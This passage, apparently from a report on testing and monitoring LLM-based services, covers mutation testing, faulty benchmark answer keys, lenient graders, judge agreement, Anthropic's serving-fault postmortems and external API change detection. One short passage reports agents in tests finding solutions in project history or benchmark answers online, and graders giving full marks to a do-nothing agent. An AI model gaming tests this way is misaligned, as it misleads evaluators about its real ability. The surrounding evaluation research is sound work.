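| Failed turns | 3.6% | 36% | 0.9% | 3.2 points |
| Failed long reports | 8.0% | 30% | 0.3% | 9.7 points |
| Response time in normal mode | 40 seconds | 63% | 0.9% | 46% |
| Repeated requests | 13.6% | 76% | 0.8% | 18.1 points |
| Repeated requests after a failure | 51.5% | 18% | 0.6% | 35.5 points |
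| Naming the operating company unasked | 1.6% | 34% | 0.7% | 2.1 points |
| Using a file template with no file | 1.1% | 24% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |

Failures would have to almost double, from 3.6% to 6.8% of turns, for the gate to detect the increase reliably, and repeated requests would have to rise from 13.6% to 31.7%. Ren and Ahn conclude that at current traffic the gate catches only large regressions.

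The planted defects were also easy to recognise. A simple rule can spot a blank answer, but the rules for failed turns found only a third of the failures that a language model found in the logs, so the gate could miss a rise in the other two thirds. Ren and Ahn have not yet used the gate on a real release.

A team can also plant the fault in the prompt. Maiorano (2026) did this in *LLM Readiness Harness* with a system that routes support tickets to departments. One altered prompt left out key safety rules and another biased the choice of department. The gate blocked both prompts on each of two sets of 60 tickets.

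Removing the safety rules cut the share of replies that complied with policy from over 90% to zero, a drop almost any gate would detect. The biased prompt was a harder test because it lowered compliance on the IT tickets only from 93.3% to 91.5%, or about one extra violation, and the gate still blocked it. However, Maiorano's table contains no result for an unchanged prompt. Taken literally, the paper's rule that a run with policy violations cannot pass would also have blocked the original prompts, which produced two violations on one set and four on the other. An A/A test, which compares an unchanged prompt with itself, would have shown whether the gate was sensitive or simply blocked everything.

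### Mutation testing

Mutation testing plants faults systematically. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, such as a missing line or "less than" in place of "greater than". The tests "kill" a copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails on it. The kill rate is the share of mutants killed. A mutant may survive because the tests are weak or because the change does not affect the program's behaviour. No test can kill the second kind, called an equivalent mutant.

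In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) applied the method to RTLLM, a benchmark in which language models design digital circuits. Each task comes with a reference design and a program that tests the model's circuit. Bhadra mutated 46 of the reference designs and found a median kill rate of 74%. For 33 designs, the rate was below 95%, Bhadra's minimum for a trustworthy test. One test passed an adder even after a mutation inverted its output. The tests were worst on the designs with the most mutants, where the median kill rate was 61%. A model could therefore get credit for a broken circuit, especially a complicated one.

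Bhadra's own benchmark first appeared to do much better, with all 60 tests above 95%, but the tool had left out 72 mutants that Bhadra had judged equivalent. When Bhadra ran them, the tests killed 36, so at least half of those judgements were wrong. With all 72 included, 49 tests met the minimum. The tool had also counted mutants that did not compile and mutants that only a separate mathematical check had caught, and correcting this reduced the number of tests that met the minimum to 46.

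Another bug made the tool report a kill rate of 100% without testing anything when the hidden test files were missing, because every mutant failed with the same setup error. The tool now runs the unmodified design first and stops if that fails. Bhadra also tried the tool on a test that always passes, and it correctly reported 0%. Other mutation tools can use both checks.

Xiong and colleagues used mutation testing on the code around AI agents and found that existing tests caught about a third of the planted faults. The shop could do the same with its own harness. It could also delete one rule at a time from the assistant's prompt, or change £40 to £400 in a stored reply, and see which tests fail. If no test fails when a rule is deleted, the rule either has no test or has no effect on the assistant.

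### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

For ordinary software, there is fairly good evidence that mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate edits, can stand in for real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). Tests that detected, or "killed", more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the earlier tests had missed. The other 27% included faults that small edits don't imitate well, such as a missing step in an algorithm.

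Artificial faults are less certain to resemble real ones in models than in ordinary software. A wrong comparison sign looks like a programmer's mistake, but a model update may damage only one subset of requests. Ren and Ahn spread their defects randomly over users and acknowledge that real defects may cluster. Their gate would probably have more difficulty detecting a fault that affected only a few heavy users. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect agents' failures, counts artificial faults as evidence only if they meet a standard of admissibility.

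The shop can avoid part of the problem by reusing faults it has already had. If an old prompt led to wrong refunds, the shop can put it back in a test environment and see whether the gate blocks it. The shop still needs artificial faults to test for kinds it hasn't had.

### Neuron coverage

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise, usually as the share of its lines that run. Line coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same code with different numbers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons (the network's small computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. The reasoning is that a neuron no test has activated may be responsible for untested behaviour.

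In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs with a method that deliberately raised neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and led the network to favour particular answers. This may be partly because a neuron, unlike a line of code, rarely corresponds to one rule. An odd-looking image can activate many neurons without resembling anything the network will receive in use.

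In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) agreed that counting single neurons is too crude, and instead measured how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. Their measure rose with the diversity of a test suite and helped a search program find more errors. These results are a good reason to use coverage to search for varied inputs, but they do not establish high coverage as evidence that a network is reliable.

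A shop that rents its model can't see the model's neurons, but it can list the rules in its refund policy and the kinds of request in its logs, then check that each has test cases.

### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key can make a good system look bad. Two groups independently audited the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used. The first audit, in *SABER* (2025), flagged 24. In one, the answer key required the agent to issue a compensation certificate that the airline's policy forbade. In others, the customer asked to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file, and the key accepted only one.

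Correcting the airline tasks raised scores substantially and changed which model came first. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3%, a Qwen3 model 49.3% and GPT-5 45.3%. On the corrected version, GPT-5 scored 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 72.1% and Qwen3 58.5%. The original differences were small enough to be partly noise, but a company that chose a model by those scores could have picked the wrong one. The corrections also clarified vague instructions, so some of the increase comes from easier tasks.

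The second audit, reported in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both listed as faulty. They disagreed on the other nine, which suggests that deciding whether a task is faulty takes some judgement.

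When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they had found faulty, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents passed a faulty task on all five attempts less than 2% of the time. That rate is low partly because the researchers began their audit by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed.

Faulty tasks also distort measures of reliability. The next table shows average scores for the 13 agents that Princeton University lists for the full benchmark, and for the 13 it lists for the 26 tasks that remained after the first audit.

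| Average score | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Overall robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Rabanser and colleagues explain the change in calibration by noting that an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent that fails a faulty task every time gets a perfect consistency score for it. Removing such tasks can therefore lower an agent's consistency score even though it improves the benchmark.

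Checking every answer by hand is expensive, so a team can use statistics to choose which ones to check. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a statistical theory of test questions to the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks to find such errors. Of the 200 questions it ranked most suspicious, 95% had labelling problems.

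Language models can also help find faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for them in τ-bench. Judged by the researchers' own list, GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks and Claude found 96%, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's were wrong. Someone still has to read the flagged tasks, but can probably skip most of the others.

A check on a test's reference answers is less useful if it repeats the mistakes that produced them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that appeared both when a program generated the reference answers and when it replayed them. If a script miscalculates a shop's returns period, for example, running it again will produce the same wrong date.

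### Graders that accept too much

These audits mostly looked for correct work that a grader had marked as wrong. Kirgis and colleagues told the models to skip any run that had passed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise examined 150 runs that had received a failing score. Such an audit can only raise scores, because it doesn't check for bad work that passed.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that checking labels alone is not enough for agents. Their success depends on how instructions, reference programs, grading code and the environment interact. The grader itself has to judge work whose quality the tester already knows. The shop could use four kinds:

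| What the grader receives | Correct verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The assistant refunds £40 to the right customer. |
| No action at all | Fail | The assistant does nothing. |
| A near-miss | Fail | It refunds £41, or skips the identity check. |
| A harmless variation | Pass | It looks up the order twice before paying. |

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, ran such checks on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The grader gave all the right verdicts on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it rejected a do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses per task. On another 23, a do-nothing agent got full marks because the correct behaviour was to leave the database unchanged and the grader checked nothing else.

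The shop would have the same problem when testing how its assistant handles a request for a refund that the policy forbids. If the test script only checks that no money left the account, an assistant that crashed would pass. The script also has to check that the customer received an explanation.

Other benchmarks had similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues removed a block of changes from the correct solution and still got full marks on 36 of 106 programming tasks in DeepSWE. In Agents' Last Exam, one grader checked the totals in a set of customer transactions but not which customer each belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". These experiments used artificial errors, so they don't show how often real agents benefit from the gaps.

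A model can look for faults in a grader, but its findings need to be tested. For Agents' Last Exam, a model that read the grading code reported 723 possible faults. A second model rejected all but 158, usually because the behaviour was intended or the first model had exaggerated its importance. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of the remaining 158 and confirmed 36. Nearly all of the other 34 results were inconclusive, mostly because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup.

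### Agreement between judges

When a model or a person judges the replies, a team can ask a second judge to grade them too. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. If two judges each pass 90% of replies, they will agree on 82% of them even if they decide at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges agree on 91% of replies, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two audits of τ-bench, which agreed on 82% of tasks, have a κ of 0.64.

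Ren and Ahn had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently assess 107 SharpInsight sessions. When each model directly labelled how a session had gone for the user, the agreement between them (κ) was 0.63. It rose to 0.81 when the models answered narrower factual questions and fixed rules turned the answers into a label. For the quality of individual replies, Ren and Ahn used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than from the judges or chance. This correlation was 0.81 for an overall score from 1 to 5 and 0.86 for a checklist score.

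Agreement between the models varied widely by question. They almost always agreed on whether a reply reached a conclusion (κ = 0.93), but agreed much less on whether it claimed too much (κ = 0.21), which Opus flagged in 53 cases and Sonnet in 15. Ren and Ahn left out questions whose κ, rounded to two decimals, was below 0.60. This is sensible in practice, but it biases the comparison in the checklist's favor because the same two models were bound to agree more on the remaining questions. A fairer test would choose the questions using one set of sessions and measure agreement on another.

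Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. These two models come from the same company and may share biases, and they also received the same evidence. To save money, Ren and Ahn's first version showed the judges only the beginning and end of long answers. An audit found that they typically saw about 6% of a long report. On this shortened text, 90% of reports appeared free of contradictions. When the judges read 20 reports in full, they found only one free of contradictions, and the average quality score for those 20 fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed this problem, because both saw the same excerpts.

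Rules need checking as well. One of Ren and Ahn's rules was meant to find users asking for a human, but it matched a Chinese word that is also part of the term for "artificial intelligence", so 87% of its hits were about AI.

A model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same input. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools, uses a model to check answers against a list of facts. Zhang and colleagues gave this judge the same input twice for each of 500 tasks, at temperature zero, and its verdict changed on 72. It also rejected correct paraphrases on 47 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40, errors that a few lines of ordinary code would avoid.

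For the shop, the best way to check a judging model is to compare its grades with those experienced staff give to a sample of replies. The staff should read the full conversation, and two of them should grade some of the same replies. If they disagree with each other as often as with the model, the criterion is probably too vague.

### Measuring the intended quality

A test can have correct answers and consistent judges and still measure the wrong thing. Researchers call this a lack of construct validity. A well-known example comes from *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), which asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June.

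Every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed this out and tested the models on numbers that were not prime. They concluded that the March model tended to answer "prime" and the June model "not prime", whatever the number. In their view, GPT-4 had changed its default answer rather than lost an ability.

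The researchers then added an equal number of non-primes, so the critique of the all-prime test does not apply to the revised paper's figures, which show a fall from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, so the June result fits the critics' explanation. But 84% is too high for a fixed answer, which suggests that the March model could do part of the task with this prompt. Its reasoning was not always sound, though. In one published reply, it correctly called 19,997 prime after trying divisors only up to 41, then wrote that it had checked every odd number up to the square root, about 141.

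*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks measured abilities with vague or disputed definitions, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A shop that wants to measure a model's "helpfulness" should first decide whether a polite refusal counts as helpful.

Test settings can also affect what a score measures. Bhadra first limited every model's answer to 4,096 tokens, and some models reached the limit before they produced a usable design. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, one model rose from fifth place to first and solved 43 of 60 tasks instead of 28. The first test had partly measured how briefly the models reasoned. Other things also changed between runs, including the program that read the answers, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

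Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading logs of agents' runs to find out why they passed or failed. In programming tests, agents have found the solution in the project's later history, and in web research tests, they have found the benchmark's answers online. Scores can also be too low, as when an overly strict rule for numerical answers lowered Claude Opus 4.5's measured accuracy on one benchmark by 17%. Reading every log is too slow, but a team could read a random sample of both passes and failures.

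Measures based on users' behaviour need the same scrutiny. Ren and Ahn planned to treat a user's return within seven days as a sign of success. But only 60% of users came back after a success, while 79% came back after a failure, presumably because many wanted to try again. When Ren and Ahn stopped counting returns in which the user repeated the request, the figures became 56% after a success and 48% after a failure. Repeated requests are more common after failures, so part of this improvement comes from how the new measure is defined.

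### Predicting failures in use

For a team that wants to release a new version, the most important check is whether good test results lead to fewer failures in use. Ren and Ahn's live data show that their failure measure corresponds to real problems for users. After a failed turn, 52% of users' next messages repeated the request, compared with 13% after a successful one. When a session ended in failure, the user's next session repeated the task 39% of the time, compared with 6% otherwise. These figures validate a measure of live traffic, but they don't show that an offline suite could have predicted the failures.

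Research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides more direct evidence that passing a test may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite its finding that the software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the program changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench. Many had problems with readability or project standards, which the tests did not cover.

Kirgis and colleagues also looked at τ-bench tasks in which a simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A company with many insistent customers might therefore see very different results from the two models. This prediction is plausible, but it is based on 13 tasks, and the researchers did not test it with real customers.

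None of these studies compared how often versions with different offline scores failed after release. Such a study would be hard for one company to do. The company would release only versions that passed its tests, so their scores might all be similar. After 12 releases, the correlation between test scores and live failure rates would have to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and customers' requests would have changed between the first release and the last.

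The shop can learn more from individual failures. For each serious one, it can check whether the suite contained a similar case and whether that case passed. If there was no similar case, the suite has a gap. If there was one and it passed, the oracle may be too lenient, or the failure may be too rare to show up in a few runs. The shop can also replay a known incident, such as the 2026 faults in Claude Code, to see whether its tests would have raised an alarm. The replay should include some normal weeks to check that the tests don't also raise alarms when nothing is wrong.

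## Watching the service while it runs

Good offline results do not guarantee few failures in use, so a team has to keep testing during a release and after it. Before releasing a new version to everyone, the team can try it on a few customers, or test it without exposing any customers to it. It can also check the running service for faults and for unannounced changes by the supplier.

### What each method detects, and how soon

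| Method | How it works | What it detects best | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The new version receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. | Crashes, slow replies, broken formats and disagreements with the old version | Hours |
| Canary release | A small share of customers gets the new version. | Large increases in failures | Hours for severe faults, days or weeks for others |
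| A/B test | The team splits customers at random between two versions. | Differences in what customers do, such as asking for a human | Days or weeks |
| Scheduled rerun | A fixed suite runs against the live service every hour or day. | Unannounced changes that affect the suite's cases | The next run for a large fault, many runs for a small one |
| Sampled human review | Staff read randomly chosen conversations. | Subtle errors that no automatic check looks for | Often weeks |
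| User reports | Customers complain or click "thumbs down". | Faults that nobody anticipated | Hours to weeks, depending on severity |

A shadow run is safe only if the shop disconnects the new version's tools. Otherwise, the shop might pay every refund twice. A shadow run works best for the first reply in a conversation, because the customer's next message responds to the old version's reply.

How long a canary release takes depends on traffic. Suppose the shop's assistant has 1,000 conversations a day, 4% of them fail, and the new version gets 5% of the traffic. The shop needs about five days for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the new version fails 8% of the time, and almost ten weeks if it fails 5% of the time. An A/B test with an even split would need about two weeks for the smaller difference, but it would give the worse version to ten times as many customers each day.

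Human review is slow to find rare faults. If 0.8% of replies are faulty, staff have to read 373 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty one, which takes more than seven weeks at 50 a week. User reports cover far more conversations, but Anthropic warns that they are sparse, lean towards severe problems and rarely explain what went wrong. An increase in complaints is worth investigating, but it doesn't measure the failure rate.

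When a team finds a fault, it can roll back to the old version. If the failure rate then returns to normal, the new version was probably the cause. A rollback cannot recover refunds that the assistant has already paid, and a shop that rents its model can roll back only while the supplier still offers the old version.

### Claude's serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

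The longest-lasting fault was in routing. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

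Tests on a correctly configured server could not have found this fault. A quality test on the live service would have needed about 7,600 cases at first, when the pass rate would have fallen by only 0.8 points even if every misrouted reply had failed. That figure assumes run-to-run noise of 5.4%, as in Lee's study of 14 models. In the worst hour, about 70 cases would have been enough. A conventional check would have been much quicker, because the routing software could have raised an alarm whenever a short request reached a server reserved for long ones, without anyone judging the replies.

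On 25 August, a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some outputs. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. An automatic scan for unexpected characters could have caught this during a canary release, probably within hours. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and has since added such a test to its release process.

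The remaining fault was in the software that chooses each token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and this software picks from only the most likely ones. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround on 26 August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

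A unit test (an automatic check of one small piece of code) could have compared the approximate method with an exact one on the same numbers, across many batch sizes. It would have needed the same compiler settings as the live service, because the bug depended on them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software developer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests. The test code that Anthropic published for this bug only printed the outputs. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

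Anthropic used benchmarks, spot checks and small canary groups, but these checks missed the decline. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and fix the mistake, so the final program still passes a test that checks nothing else. Counting the errors along the way would make such a test more sensitive.

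Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the company had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users whose detailed reports helped it isolate the faults. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

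### Testing on the setup that customers use

Many teams evaluate a model on one processor and then serve it on several. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can change a medical model's output. They ran the language model HuatuoGPT2-7B on an ordinary setup and on two GPUs with DeepSpeed, a program that spreads a model across processors, using the same weights, prompts and decoding settings for both.

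The outputs differed for 25% of 14,369 questions from a US medical dataset, 26% of 34,253 from a Chinese one and 46% of 16,407 from a third collection. Either output, or both, could be correct, so these figures do not show that the answers got worse. The comparison also lacks a baseline of repeated runs on one setup, so some of the differences may be noise. Kübler and colleagues counted only changes between right and wrong answers, and found that new serving software or hardware affected at most 2.8% of a small Llama model's results.

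Wang and colleagues also searched for slightly altered images that a model classified correctly on one GPU but incorrectly on several. In one test, the model recognised an abdominal CT scan on one GPU but called it a chest X-ray on two. The search succeeded for 21% to 98% of images, depending on the model and software. A hospital would not see failure rates like these, because the researchers looked for inputs on which the setups disagreed, but some models are close to changing their answer on many images. Running only the most sensitive layers at higher numerical precision reduced the search's average success rate on two GPUs from 56% to 21%.

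A team can test for this by running its whole suite on the servers, settings and software that customers use. If that is too expensive, it can run a sample on both that setup and its test setup, then compare the difference in results with the variation between two runs on the same setup.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes did not affect the interface developers use to call the model directly.

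On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, and it accepted that trade-off. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

An A/B test could have settled which of the two settings users preferred, if it had measured how often people finished their tasks or had to ask again. More offline tests would not have settled this. Counting how many people changed the setting back would have been misleading, because most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the option to change it more visible.

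On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce the work needed to resume a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier steps and began to repeat itself. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

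A test for this fault would start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send several messages and check that the program deletes the old reasoning only once. Most test suites use short, uninterrupted sessions and would miss it. Monitoring could also have helped, because the repeated deletions prevented the service from reusing stored parts of the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. A chart of how often reuse failed in resumed sessions should have shown a jump soon after the release.

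Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when using Claude Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but a trial on one known bug doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary changes.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. It had seen no regression in several weeks of internal testing. After complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

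The same broad suite would probably have caught the problem before release. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were, and one drop among many results can occur by chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance less likely, and removing one line was easy enough to justify acting on imperfect evidence. The company released the line on the same day as Opus 4.7, so either could have caused a fall in live results. Releasing them a week apart would have made the cause easier to find.

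Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. It plans gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might lower quality.

### Checking a model from outside

A customer who rents a model sees only its replies and perhaps some of its output probabilities. The simplest check is to ask the same questions regularly and compare the scores. A more general method collects many replies to the same prompts at two times, then tests whether replies from different times differ more than replies from the same time. This can reveal a change in wording even if the score stays the same.

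Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, propose a much cheaper method for suppliers that return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly from request to request, so the tester repeats the request and averages the values for each token. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

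S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log-probabilities in the two periods. If "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and "Hi" from −1.20 to −1.04, S is (0.12 + 0.16)/2, or 0.14. To check whether 0.14 is more than noise, the tester randomly splits all the requests into two groups many times and counts how often S is at least 0.14.

The researchers tried three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made each version by training a model further on a few examples, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. The AUC in the table is the probability that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5.

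| Method | Prompts in each test | Average AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on fixed questions | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of replies | 25 prompts with 50-token replies | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probabilities | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The uncertainty ranges for the log-probability method and the fixed questions overlap, so the method's clear advantage over the questions is its price. The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the tester accepts, so it can't be read from the AUC alone. A year of hourly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms for a model that never changed.

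For live services, the researchers therefore set a far stricter rule. They compared each day's results with the previous day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model at a single provider, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

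Nobody has confirmed most of these changes, and some may be harmless. In one case, the token names changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The method can detect a single step of further training, so an alarm shows that something has changed but not whether it has got worse.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the replies. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the reply. At temperature zero, rounding and other small variations in serving make the model alternate between the two. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and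 the reply then starts with the same token every time.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. They then sampled five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and three times each in every later test. If nothing has changed and the two tokens are equally likely, three replies to one prompt agree 25% of the time, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would each give three identical replies only about 0.1% of the time.

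This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly tests. Comparing longer replies reached only 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. The public log of the provider Together AI confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so an alarm under this rule comes several days late.

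These tests work best when a change affects every request. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly probe would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. The tests would also have missed the three faults in Claude Code, because the service that developers call directly had not changed. An outsider has to test the whole product to detect those faults.

### A daily test of Claude Opus 5.5

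LiveNerf, NinjaHawk's open-source project, tests a model through Claude Code to check the common suspicion that companies quietly weaken their models after launch (*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, 2026). The project began two and a half days after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so it could not detect any earlier change.

NinjaHawk first ran 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects four times each. The model got about 97% of them right every time or wrong every time, so the daily test uses only 78 questions that it sometimes gets right, plus 12 as a control. The version of Claude Code, the prompts and the grading stay fixed.

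| Period | Accuracy | Change from days 1–10 | Median output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 58.4% | n/a | 588 |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | +0.7 points (standard error 1.8) | 606 |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | −1.5 points (standard error 1.8) | 594 |

Neither change is significant. At the 5% level, the smallest detectable change is about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × 1.8 = 5.0 points. LiveNerf uses a stricter 1% level, which raises the multiplier to about 3.4 and the threshold to 6.2 points. NinjaHawk's own estimate is 6.6 points. The 95% interval for the last ten days runs from −5.0 to +2.0 points, so the data are consistent with either no change or a moderate decline.

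If only these 78 questions were affected, a five-point change on this panel would change the score on all 2,336 questions by less than 0.2 points, so it is not equivalent to a five-point change on an ordinary benchmark. The panel also does not detect losses on questions the model previously answered reliably.

NinjaHawk also checked the test on known changes. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to medium reduced accuracy by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.9, and output tokens by 26%. Low effort reduced accuracy by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, and tokens by 62%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 reduced accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3, and tokens by 23%. None of the accuracy losses was statistically significant.

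The medium-effort result is relevant to the 2026 faults because Anthropic made the same change to Claude Code's default in March. If the true loss was 4.2 points, LiveNerf would detect it in only about 40% of ten-day periods at its 1% significance level. A one-quarter drop in output length would be much easier to notice. The median length stayed within about 3% of its starting value in the daily results, which is some evidence against a hidden cut in reasoning effort.

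NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of the questions and found eight with answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 that were ambiguous. This is partly a result of how the questions were selected, since an unclear question may make a model's answers vary. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged so that the periods stayed comparable. That is reasonable for detecting change, although a better model could score lower on a question with a wrong key.

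### A gate on the customer's side

*Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti and colleagues, describes how a customer can respond to a suspected change. The customer runs the gate on test cases grouped by risk and records the model's name and the time of every run. If a group misses its limit, the customer can change the prompt or the workflow, or switch to a fallback model, and then test again.

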